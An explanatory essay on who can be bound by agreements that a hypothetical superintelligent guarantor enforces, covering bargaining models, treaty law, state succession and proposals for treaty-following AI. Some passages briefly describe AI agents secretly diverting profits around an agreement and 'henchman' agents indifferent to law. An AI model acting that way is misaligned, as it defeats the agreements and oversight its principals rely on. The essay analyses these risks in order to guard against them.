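# Who can be a party to agreements enforced by a superintelligence

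## What would a superintelligent guarantor do, and what makes someone a party?

A superintelligent guarantor is a hypothetical AI system that makes other actors keep the agreements they have chosen to make. "Superintelligent" means far more capable than people or organisations at nearly every kind of thinking. The guarantor's role is deliberately limited to enforcement, so it makes no policy. If two states agree to scrap a class of weapons, for example, it checks that both have done so and stops or punishes the one that cheats. It leaves them alone if they have agreed to nothing. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss such a system because it might end arms races and let rivals share the gains from advanced AI, without a world government that decides how everyone should live.

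An enforcer of agreements has to know whom each agreement binds. This is mostly a clerical matter when two adults have a written contract. It is much harder when the signatory is a state whose government may fall next year, or a company that may have new owners by then.

### Why rivals would want a guarantor

Two hostile neighbours spend heavily on their armies, though both would rather spend the money on something else. Neither stops, because whichever disarms first has only the other's word that it won't attack. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that came out of discussions at a retreat of the research group Forethought, extends this to war in general, drawing on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to war. They fight anyway because they conceal how strong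 they are, or because neither can guarantee that it will keep its promises.

A simple calculation shows how promises fail when power is shifting. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by going to war. A rising state would win a war today with probability 0.5, and in ten years with probability 0.9. Fighting today gives each side an expected 0.4. In ten years the risen state could expect 0.8 from fighting, so it will accept no settlement worth less than that, which leaves its rival at most 0.2. The rival therefore does better to attack now. Both sides would do better with a permanent even split, which would give each 0.5, but they have no way to make it hold after the balance of power has shifted. In this simple model, the rival does better to attack whenever the expected shift in the odds is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

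People within a country can sign contracts with strangers because the state's courts will act against whoever breaks them. Great powers have no such enforcer for agreements with each other. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended the "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies this idea to space, where superintelligent surveillance would prevent anarchy among distant settlements.

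Powerful AI makes the gap worse, at least if it can give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. States now keep many promises to protect their reputation or avoid sanctions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a "power shift problem" in which a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state about to become dominant, so an aggressive state could sign an agreement, wait and then break it. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but their argument holds as long as rivals fear it.

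### From Bostrom's singleton to a jointly built enforcer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of the guarantor in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom observed that such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. He valued singletons because they could solve coordination problems, including arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space. He also warned that when one state goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it an example, but a bad singleton would have no such neighbours.

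Bostrom's quiet machine holds certain conditions in place, but he leaves open who chose them, so it is not yet a guarantor in the sense used here. The later proposals add the idea that rivals would write the terms themselves.

They also need a reason to think that a machine could stay faithful to its terms. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest argument for this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. An institution staffed by such systems could store its mandate as whole minds that had discussed edge cases with the founders at length and could judge situations no written text covered. Digital error correction and copies in many places would protect these stored minds from decay and accident. To stop the staff from drifting away from the mandate,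 the institution could wake a freshly reset copy for each important decision, let many copies with slightly different histories vote, and have some systems supervise and test others. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue a mandate such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

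They consider preserving information and fending off attackers the more solid steps. Giving AI systems the intended goals in the first place is an unsolved problem, and they cannot rule out every source of drift. Their claim is about what determined builders could eventually do. They mention only in passing the consequence that matters most here, which is that actors who disagree deeply could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and arm those systems to enforce it.

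*Freeing Thucydides* bases its whole case on that possibility. It predicts that competition for control of the future will end in one of two ways. Either one actor outgrows the rest, or the outcome stays uncertain long enough that everyone prefers to negotiate, giving up military power in exchange for a guaranteed share. AI systems would work out the deal and then hold the weapons. The essay cites precedents for governments creating an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they federated. Small agreements could come first and grow into comprehensive ones. One reader objected that rising stakes might instead make the uncertainty intolerable, leading someone to strike before a deal is ready. The essay only partly addresses that danger. It grants that fast change makes commitment harder and expresses the hope that the same pressure will push rivals to bargain.

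Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the enforcement mechanisms. One option is a self-commitment device. Each side either hands certain decisions to AI systems that will retaliate if the other side cheats, even when retaliation no longer serves their owner, or installs systems that will damage their owner if it breaks the deal. The other side then inspects the device. Inspection is the weak point, because a state that can hide a weapons programme can perhaps also hide how its device would really behave.

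The alternative is to build one enforcer together. In the paper's version, the United States and China create an impartial military strong enough to deter either of them, controlled by AI systems whose only task is to enforce the terms and otherwise keep order. A long-standing objection to a world police force is that whoever captures it wins everything. Forethought replies that a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. But *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that reading a model's internal parameters is not enough to predict how it will behave, and that either side might sabotage a system they both train. The essay argues that rivals need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. That seems right for a first deal of limited scope, but less reassuring for a permanent one.

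A guarantor could support agreements without punishing anyone. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, distinguishes an enforcer, which punishes defectors, from an arbitrator, which only tells each side whether the other's commitment is sincere. Parties who dislike the idea of an enforcer might accept an arbitrator, and if several parties of comparable ability build it together, each can be fairly sure that no other has secretly biased it. But reading the intentions of an advanced AI may take far more computing power than the AI has. Leskelä notes that researchers still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would need more computing power as the AIs it assessed grew, and the gains from honest dealing would have to be large enough to justify using it.

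Two related proposals are more modest and nearer-term. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states, verifying compliance without exposing secrets. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that people publicly agree now that anyone who gains by defecting should lose more than they gained, so that a later superintelligence will know what people wanted done about defection. The parties would sign before the enforcer exists, and it would have to work out from the record who they were.

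### An invented example and three questions

A made-up case helps separate the issues. States A and B lead the world in AI, and developer D, a company based in A, owns the most capable systems. In a single agreement, all three promise to share future resources in fixed proportions, including any new wealth from AI and space, and not to build certain weapons. A's president, B's premier and D's chief executive sign it. The agreement has no end date, and a guarantor that A and B built together enforces it.

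Whether the agreement can bind a signatory depends on that signatory's capacity, meaning whatever an actor needs to take on an obligation of its own. D is a legal person that can owe money and lose in court. It is less clear whether D can owe a duty to state B on the same footing as state A does.

Authority to bind is the standing to create obligations for others by one's own consent. Someone can have capacity without this authority. An ordinary adult, for example, can promise only on their own behalf. A's president, signing for A, creates duties for hundreds of millions of people and may personally owe nothing. Anyone affected who did not consent, directly or through someone with authority, is a third party, and a guarantor that only enforces agreements has no obvious grounds for holding third parties to this one.

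When a signatory changes, it may be unclear whether it is still the same party. A may have a revolution, B may split in two, or a rival may buy D. Lawyers call the passing of obligations from one actor to its replacement "succession". Courts and diplomats usually settle such cases afterwards, through argument and bargaining. A guarantor needs an answer in advance, because as soon as A has had a revolution, the guarantor must either keep enforcing against A or stop.

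### What it takes to be a party

The first requirement for being a party is free consent. A party that signs away a share of its future at gunpoint has not really consented. A guarantor makes free consent harder to secure because, as Leskelä points out, the ability to commit works for threats as well as promises. If the guarantor enforced every registered commitment, B could register a commitment to attack unless A signs, and A would then sign. So a guarantor that cares about consent must refuse to enforce some commitments.

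It is difficult to decide how much pressure invalidates consent. *Freeing Thucydides* expects leaders to accept a settlement because the alternative is a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months. If that much pressure invalidates consent, hardly any agreement between great powers would be valid. A workable rule probably has to distinguish dangers that already exist from dangers the other side created to extract a signature, though in an arms race each side's weapons are partly both.

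Consent also has to be informed, but a party doesn't need to know how things will turn out. The resource-sharing deals that Forethought describes depend on that ignorance, since A and B agree to split the future because neither knows who would otherwise win it. Someone who loses a fair bet will regret it but has no grounds for complaint. A party may have grounds, though, if it later realizes that it reasoned badly from the evidence it had at the time, perhaps because it never understood what it was giving away. Societies stop children from signing long employment contracts for roughly this reason. There is no such rule for heads of state, and some of them will be relying on AI advice they do not fully understand.

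A group also needs a procedure that turns many opinions into one answer. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) reviews the definition of an agent that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it wants things to be, and it acts to close the gap between them. A simple robot, List and Pettit's own example, meets this definition, and an organised group can too. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) traces this idea to the philosopher Peter French, who held that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules convert the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation.

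A group fails to be an agent when its rules give no coherent answer, which can happen even when every member is consistent. Suppose A's cabinet of three votes on whether A must now hand over B's share.

| Minister | Has B complied so far? | If B has complied, must A pay? | Must A pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

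The cabinet holds that B has complied, that compliance means A must pay, and that A need not pay, even though no minister has made a mistake. List and Pettit's work on group judgement developed around this kind of case. The usual repair is to let some votes settle others, for example by voting on the two premises and accepting whatever follows. Here A pays if the votes on the premises govern and refuses if the vote on payment does, so a guarantor has to know which rule A follows before it can know what A has decided.

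Some philosophers deny that a group has any agency beyond the sum of its members' agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues instead that well-organised corporations plausibly meet the conditions for free will: intentional agency, a choice between real alternatives, and control over what they do. In practice, the guarantor can mostly leave this question unsettled, as courts do when they hold companies to their contracts. But if the sceptics are right, an agreement with A is really an agreement with the particular people who make up A, and as they die or leave, it becomes much harder to say who still owes anything.

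A party must be able to carry out its decisions as well as make them. States and companies can act only through agents, and in *Law-Following AI 3* Cullen O'Keefe considers what happens when those agents are AIs. He imagines two developers, X and Y, who want to split their future profits in return for common safety standards. X worries that Y will run an AI agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second one that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to Y's shareholders, bypassing Y so that X can't claim a share. Y's directors might then be unable to keep the agreement even if they signed it in good faith. O'Keefe suggests that both firms commit to using only AI agents that obey the law and regard themselves as bound by the agreement, and let a neutral inspector check. He does not claim that this would be foolproof.

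A guarantor would ease X's worry, since it could presumably find the cheques. It would not help Y, because a party that cannot control its own agents will face penalties for breaches it never chose. Such a party should think hard before signing any agreement a guarantor will enforce.

A party must also have something to gain or lose. Without a possible gain it has no reason to sign, and most enforcement works by threatening a loss. The self-commitment devices in the Forethought paper, for example, need something of their owner's to damage. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, the only kind of rival with whom there is nothing to negotiate is one that values the other side's losses for their own sake. The destruction of war doesn't count as a loss to such a rival, so avoiding war creates no surplus for the two sides to share. An overwhelmingly strong guarantor could physically prevent a breach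 even by someone with nothing to lose, but that would be restraining them rather than holding them to a promise.

The last condition is that a party has an identity somebody can track. Standard models of signalling between states assume that a state's "type", its underlying aims, stays fixed. Patell and Guest object that it can swing widely, because the people in charge change and because the same people change their minds. They call this the type shift problem. A rival reassured by today's government may reasonably doubt the next one. A guarantor would solve the problem for B by holding A to its word whatever A comes to want. To do that, it needs a test of what counts as A that doesn't depend on A's aims, since the agreement has to survive a change in them. The test could be territory, population, legal continuity, or control of the army and the treasury. These criteria agree in quiet times,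 but after a civil war each may identify a different entity as A.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that keeps detailed records of its founders. It could use these records to predict what the founders would have thought about a new situation, and settle ambiguities accordingly. It would then in effect still be consulting the president who signed for A long after A's citizens had chosen someone else.

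### Valid agreements and enforceable ones

An agreement is valid if the parties had the capacity to make it, the signatories had authority, and consent was free and informed. It is enforceable if somebody can make the parties perform. An agreement can be enforceable without being valid, as when a robber enforces a promise made at knifepoint, or valid without being enforceable, as when two great powers sign a disarmament treaty that nobody is strong enough to enforce. The distinction is often easy to miss in domestic courts, because the same judge decides whether a contract is valid and whether to order performance. Courts release people from contracts on grounds of duress, mistake or unconscionability (terms so lopsided that no court should uphold them), but only in fairly extreme cases, and bad judgement alone does not qualify.

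Internationally, default often takes the place of that defence. A government that inherits a treaty signed under threat, or by a ruler who had no right to sign, can stop complying and accept the consequences. Default is a crude remedy, because liars and bullies use it as readily as the wronged do, and a weak state may find the consequences unbearable when a strong one would not. Still, it limits the damage from agreements that should never have bound anyone, and a perfect guarantor would make default impossible.

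How much that matters depends on how often the parties get validity right. Let v be the chance that an agreement is valid, G the total gain if the parties carry out a valid one, and L the total loss if they carry out an invalid one. Suppose that without a guarantor, parties carry out valid agreements with probability s and escape invalid ones with probability d. The guarantor then adds an expected gain of v(1 − s)G by saving valid agreements that would have collapsed, and an expected loss of (1 − v)dL by holding parties to invalid ones they would have escaped. With s at 0.5, d at 0.9 and L equal to G (all invented numbers), it does more good than harm once v passes about 0.64. If L is ten times G, v has to pass about 0.95. The second threshold is probably more realistic for an agreement over most of the world's future resources, since losing nearly everything hurts most actors far more than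 a comparable gain helps them.

Builders could respond by letting the guarantor decide whether agreements are valid as well as enforce them. Forethought suggests that parties could agree in advance to void their deal if a specified future AI model concludes that it was badly conceived when they made it, and that society could require such clauses in some kinds of deal. The paper also considers tests of understanding for would-be parties, and limits on how much of their future anyone may stake. Such safeguards would help, and might protect weak parties better than the option to default ever has, but someone must choose the standards. A and B will disagree about how much pressure counts as duress and how much a president has to understand, and the guarantor cannot enforce anything until those questions are settled. A system that was supposed to make no policy of its own therefore needs a policy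 on validity, which its founders will have written before most of the people it governs had any say.

In the invented case, suppose A's president had no authority to give away a share of everything A will ever own, and A's courts rule so a year later. Today, A would stop paying, B would protest, and the two would negotiate. Under a guarantor that checks only the signature, A's citizens would keep paying for as long as the system runs, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate could be millions of years.

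## Who can commit a state, and whom does its signature bind?

The president in that example signed for a state, and most proposals for agreements about advanced AI also have states as the signatories. States control the armies that a settlement has to restrain and the territory where the data centres are, and they can tax and regulate people who never signed anything. They also tend to outlast the people who run them, which matters for a promise about the distant future.

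Every state also has the legal capacity to conclude treaties under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make them. The convention came into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. States that have not joined could still copy its rules into an agreement of their own.

### What two great powers would gain from a split

Forethought gives an example of why rivals might want to use this capacity. In it, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. An even split would give each 5,000 for certain.

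In the example, both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. A power with probability p of winning therefore expects a value of 4p from the gamble, the same as from a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. At even odds, this is 10², or 100 units. Each power should take any sure offer above 100 units, and the even split offers fifty times as much.

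The same reasoning shows when a power stops preferring an even split. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.70, so a power with probability p of winning prefers the split as long as 4p is at most 3.70, or p is at most about 0.925. The same limit applies to its rival, which wins with probability 1 − p, so p must also be at least about 0.075. Both powers therefore accept an even split only if each has between roughly an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

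Outside that range some deal still exists, but on the stronger side's terms.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it will accept (units) | Least the weaker side will accept (units) | Share of the total left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

These results depend heavily on the powers' dislike of risk. A power that valued every unit equally would expect 5,000.5 units from the gamble at even odds, so it would narrowly refuse the split. The results also assume that both sides agree about the odds, but even if both were overconfident, each would still accept an even split unless it put its own chance of winning above about 92%.

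Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the surplus the two sides can bargain over. Suppose the odds of winning are even today, and by next year one side will have a 90% chance, but neither can tell which. The surplus is 98% of the total today and will be 60% next year, whichever side pulls ahead. More generally, the surplus falls faster and faster as the odds move away from even, so any unpredictable movement reduces it on average. A side that is already behind can offer the leader a larger share for signing now, and both will gain.

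That gives leaders a reason to sign quickly, which conflicts with the slow procedures countries use to check their leaders. The model also treats each country as one gambler with one set of preferences, but the people who sign may have interests that differ from their country's.

### Who may sign

Under article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their state because of the office they hold. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state's competent authority names that person as its representative. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without full powers, but adopting it does not yet bind either state. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

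A signature binds a state at once if the negotiating states have agreed that it should. They can instead agree to require ratification, a second formal act. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

Domestic law gives a state little protection against its own signatory. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. Article 46 makes one narrow exception, allowing a state to contest its consent if the signatory broke a domestic rule about who may make treaties, the rule was of fundamental importance, and the breach was "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Under Article 47, a state cannot rely on private limits to its representative's authority unless the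 other side was told of them beforehand.

The rule is this strict because state B cannot be expected to master state A's constitutional law, and because A could escape any bargain it came to regret if its own courts could cancel treaties. Suppose A's courts later rule that the president lacked authority. A can contest the treaty if its constitution plainly reserves such deals to the legislature, since B should have noticed. But if the judges needed a year of argument to reach that ruling, the breach was probably not manifest, and A must keep paying.

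A guarantor could change how this rule works without changing its wording. Before anyone signed, it could read A's constitution and case law and publish its view of the president's authority. B could then hardly claim ignorance, so many more breaches would count as manifest. But A's highest court might read the constitution differently, so the founders would have to settle in advance whose reading prevails. Few countries would happily let an outside machine overrule their own judges on who may speak for them.

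### Signing because a rival is about to win

Before the First World War, international law generally upheld treaties that a victor had imposed by force. The Vienna Convention reverses this. Under article 51, consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative personally. Under article 52, a treaty is void if one side procured it by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the United Nations Charter. A state can lose the right to object to a breach of its domestic treaty-making rules if it knows about the breach and carries on with the treaty anyway, but it does not lose the right to object to coercion this way.

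Article 52 makes treaties void only for force. The conference that adopted it also passed the United Nations' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns other kinds of pressure too but does not make treaties void. A treaty that a state signs to end a trade embargo is therefore not void under article 52.

Suppose that B signs because A is months away from a decisive advantage. Under article 52, the treaty is void if A has threatened to disarm B by force as soon as it can, but not if A has only threatened to cut off B's supply of chips or medicines. The case is harder if A threatens nothing and B signs because it can guess what a dominant A would do. On a literal reading the treaty is valid, although B's fear of force has the same effect as a threat would.

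The resource example can be used to separate the fear of force from the fear of falling behind. In the example, the loser drops from 10 units to 1. If the loser instead keeps its 10 units but gains nothing from the boom, the gamble has a value of 1 + 3p, where p is the chance of winning. At even odds, it is then worth about 316 guaranteed units instead of 100. Both powers still prefer an even split as long as each has between about a 10% and a 90% chance of winning, so their preference hardly depends on the fear of force.

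A party may accept very lopsided terms only because it fears seizure. If B has a 5% chance of winning and expects A to take most of what it has, it will accept as little as 1.6 units, but if it knows that its 10 units are safe, it will hold out for about 14. B would therefore sign a treaty that gives it 5 units only out of fear of seizure.

A guarantor could refuse to enforce terms that a party would have rejected if its rival had been unable to use force. This test would protect B better than article 52 does, since B would not have to prove a threat, and it would still let a frightened state make a reasonable bargain. But it would require estimates of B's odds and preferences, which B has an incentive to misreport, and A might never agree to the test.

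### Leaders who contract for themselves

A leader can satisfy all these rules and still use the country's signature for personal benefit. A's president and B's premier might agree that the guarantor will protect each of them from removal from office, or that each country's share will go into a fund its leader controls. The danger is greater if the AI systems that negotiate for a country and control its weapons are loyal to the leader personally. The leaders of the major powers could then take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

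Article 50 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to contest its consent if another negotiating state corrupted its representative. But only the state can object, and if the corrupted representative is its leader, that leader decides whether it does. Nobody can use the remedy until the leader loses power, which the treaty itself may prevent.

The wide bargaining range makes such deals hard to detect. At even odds, any share between 1% and 99% is better for a country than no deal. A's president could accept 1,000 units instead of 5,000 in return for lifelong protection, and A would still get far more than the 100 units the gamble was worth. A guarantor that checked only whether each state gains would approve the treaty.

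The guarantor could look for evidence that the country, and not just its leader, agreed. Ratification alone is not such evidence, because the Vienna Convention defines it as an act between states, such as depositing a document, and doesn't require a parliamentary vote. A ruler who controls the foreign ministry can sign an agreement and ratify it the next day. To learn anything about domestic consent, the guarantor would need the agreement itself to require a recorded vote by a legislature that is free to refuse.

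A referendum would let the public vote on the agreement directly. The guarantor could count the ballots reliably and perhaps detect intimidation. It could do less to help voters who have heard only the government's account of a complicated deal. A bare majority would also commit a large minority to terms they had rejected.

Neither check works until the guarantor knows who the government is. After a coup, two people may each claim to be A's president, and article 7 gives the power to sign to the head of state without any method for choosing between them. A guarantor could recognise whoever controls the army and the ministries. That is easy to observe, but it means that anyone who seizes the palace gains the power to sign away the country's future. It could instead require a lawful transfer of power, and then it might have to exclude a nuclear-armed government whose weapons are the main reason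 for having a treaty. A sensible compromise would accept a government in effective control for short, reversible agreements and demand much stronger evidence of public consent for permanent ones. (How far any government can bind the next one is a separate problem.)

All this takes time, and delay shrinks the surplus. Under article 25, states can apply a treaty provisionally before it comes into force, so A and B could start at once while their legislatures deliberate. But unless they agree otherwise, either can stop by announcing that it will not join. If A's chance of winning rises to 95% before the legislatures decide, the gamble is worth 6,310 units to A, more than its 5,000 under the treaty, so A will refuse to join. A better interim deal would be a short freeze, with the guarantor stopping either side from pulling ahead until both countries have decided. The leaders would still commit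 their countries to the freeze on their own authority, but only for months.

### How the promise reaches a state's machines

Under article 29, a valid signature binds a state's whole territory unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a province of A cannot opt out because it dislikes the terms. (If the province secedes, the rules of state succession apply.) Article 29 does not settle what the treaty covers outside A. Much of what A and B promised to share is in space, and A's software may run on servers in a third country, so the parties have to cover both in the text.

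A state acts through officials, soldiers and, increasingly, AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps without detailed instructions. *Treaty-Following AI* warns about "henchmen", AI agents that are loyal to a government and indifferent to law. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about being prosecuted, but a henchman would have no such scruples or fears. The article cites experiments in which people who wanted a task done dishonestly succeeded more often when they delegated it to a machine than to another person.

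Such agents would harm honest governments too. When an agent breaks a treaty in its government's interest, outsiders cannot tell whether the government ordered it, and they may assume it did. A government that means to keep its word then cannot prove its intent.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a remedy similar to O'Keefe's law-following agents for companies. An agent would obey its government except where obedience would breach a designated treaty. Suppose A orders an agent to prepare a large computing project. The agent first looks for treaty provisions that the project might violate. If the wording is unclear, it compares plausible readings and may consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It then estimates the likelihood of a breach and refuses if that exceeds a level of legal risk, which the treaty can specify. Each side is reassured by knowing that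 the other's agents are designed this way, which could reduce the need for intrusive inspections of everything those agents do.

The evidence from 2025 on whether AI can interpret treaties was already fairly encouraging. AI-written submissions to that year's Jessup competition, a mock trial for students of international law, earned average to superior marks, although the judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. More troublingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law (rules that arise from what states do and accept as law) but had not used it to reach their own answers. Greater ability does not solve this problem, because an agent that starts from its government's preferred reading and then looks for arguments will only become more persuasive as it improves.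 A guarantor could help by giving A's and B's agents a single authoritative interpretation to work from.

The agents would not become parties to the treaty. It would limit what they do, but the duties would remain with the state. This leaves what lawyers call a responsibility gap. If an agent does something the treaty forbids, and the law treats it neither as a legal person nor as an arm of the state, then nobody has legally broken the treaty. States have a general duty to take reasonable care that activities under their control don't harm other states, but this duty may not cover a secret computing project that exceeds an agreed limit, because the project may harm nobody for years.

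*Treaty-Following AI* would close the gap through attribution, the legal rule that treats someone else's conduct as the conduct of a state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, has drafted articles on when a state is responsible for wrongful acts. The paper proposes an updated reading of those articles, under which whatever a treaty-following agent does counts as an act of the state that deployed it. It argues that making agents legal persons instead would be unnecessary and possibly counterproductive.

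Attribution to the state seems the right default for a guarantor as well. A chose to deploy the agent and can repair or replace it, and without attribution A could use machines to do forbidden work and then disown them. But under a strict rule, a hostile third country could hijack one of A's agents and make it break the treaty to get A punished. The guarantor should therefore stop every breach, but penalise A only if A ordered the breach or failed to secure its systems.

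The parties also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it covers only the defence ministry's agents, A can move the work to another department. If it covers every agent on A's territory, A becomes responsible for what private companies do.

### States that did not sign

Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A third state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly in writing, but the law presumes that it accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise.

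This rule matters for the great-power resource deal because the two powers are dividing everything. Forethought defends early deals partly by arguing that all the parties gain and nobody else is hurt. In the example, a split leaves third states no poorer only because the winner would take all 10,000 units without a deal. A third country might reply that it should have been able to claim some of those units. A and B can promise not to compete for a distant asteroid, but their treaty gives country C no duty to stay away from it, so a guarantor that drove C off would be enforcing a claim that C never accepted.

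In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. Their draft bans using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train an AI system and requires approval above 10^22. States would enforce it themselves, without an AI guarantor. Only states can be parties, and each must prevent prohibited work by anyone within its jurisdiction, so companies have duties only through their governments.

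The parties would have very unequal power. The United States and China form the first Executive Council, which can admit other members, and each member has a veto. Training runs above the lower threshold need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, wherever they take place. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's unanimous consent, so either country can block an inspection of its own territory, though both would still monitor each other independently.

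The Council can also amend the treaty, while other members can only make recommendations. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it unless the treaty says otherwise, as this one does. A country that joins therefore consents in advance to whatever the United States and China later agree. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can keep pace with AI, and they think the arrangement reflects who holds power. They are probably right about both, but the smaller countries' consent is only loosely informed, because they give it before they know what the amendments will be. A guarantor asked to enforce such amendments would need to know how far they could depart from the treaty those countries signed.

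The treaty would also try to stop countries that refuse to join from building superintelligence. They would lose access to AI chips, and members could take "protective actions" against any country that seemed to be building it, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, so they do not need to claim that the treaty binds outsiders. But lawyers disagree about how far that right allows a state to strike first. If a country joins to avoid a strike, its consent is valid only if the strike would have been lawful, because article 52 voids consent obtained by threats of unlawful force. A guarantor limited to enforcing agreements could not carry out such strikes unless its members also delegated their right of self-defence to it.

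Members can leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. They must hand over or disable their large chip clusters first, and they remain subject to protective actions after leaving. A country that objects to the ban itself would therefore gain very little by leaving. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. The terms resemble a law imposed on the world more than a bargain among willing parties, though someone who shares that fear may find them reasonable.

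Taiwan is the hardest case for a treaty among states because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status as a state is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar declaration about AI would bring the chip factories under the rules without anyone deciding whether Taiwan is a state. A guarantor could act on such a declaration because it would have the consent of the government that controls the factories. But Taiwan would take on a member's duties without getting a vote on changes to them.

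## What happens to an agreement when a state splits, merges or disappears?

The rules on signing assume that a state which signs will still exist when its duties fall due, but a permanent agreement can't rely on that. Suppose A and B each have a 0.5% chance of breaking up in any given year, an invented but not absurd figure. The chance that both are still whole is about 37% after a century and less than one in 20,000 after a thousand years.

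When a state changes shape, lawyers first ask whether it is still the same state. South Sudan broke away from Sudan in 2011 with about a quarter of the territory. Sudan was the continuing state, meaning the same legal person on less land, so it kept its treaties and its seat at the United Nations. South Sudan was a successor state, a new legal person that had replaced Sudan in responsibility for part of its territory, and it had to apply for a seat of its own. Sometimes nothing continues. Czechoslovakia ended on 31 December 1992, and both of the states that replaced it were successors. (If only the government falls, the state stays the same.)

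A continuing state normally keeps its obligations. Lawyers have proposed two rules for successor states. Under the clean slate rule, a new state starts free of its predecessor's treaties unless it chooses to take them over. Under the continuity rule, those treaties continue to bind the states that replace the old one.

### The 1978 convention

The *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) applies one rule or the other, depending on how the new state came about.

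| Event | What happens to treaties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Land passes from one existing state to another | The old owner's treaties stop applying there and the new owner's start | 15 |
| A colony becomes independent | Clean slate | 16 |
| Two states unite | The treaties of both continue, normally only on the land they covered before | 31 |
| Part of a state separates, or the whole state dissolves | The treaties continue for each new state | 34 |
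| A state survives the loss of some territory | Its treaties continue on what remains | 35 |
| Any of these | Boundaries and territorial regimes survive | 11, 12 |

A territorial regime is a set of rights or duties attached to a particular piece of land or water, such as a right of passage through a canal. When states unite or separate, their treaties continue to bind a successor unless the states concerned agree otherwise, or unless applying a treaty to that successor would defeat the treaty's purpose or radically change the conditions for its operation.

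Former colonies, which the Convention calls newly independent states, have more choice. They are not bound by their old ruler's treaties, but they can join most of the multilateral ones by sending a notice, without asking the other members.

The argument for giving former colonies a clean slate is that the colonial power made the treaties for its own purposes and the colony had no say. Critics reply that other peoples have had no say either. Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971 after a war, but it was legally a province, not a colony, so the Convention's rules would have required it to inherit Pakistan's treaties. The International Law Commission's draft would have given a clean slate to any state formed in circumstances like those of a colony. The conference removed that clause, presumably because almost any separatist movement could claim that it applied.

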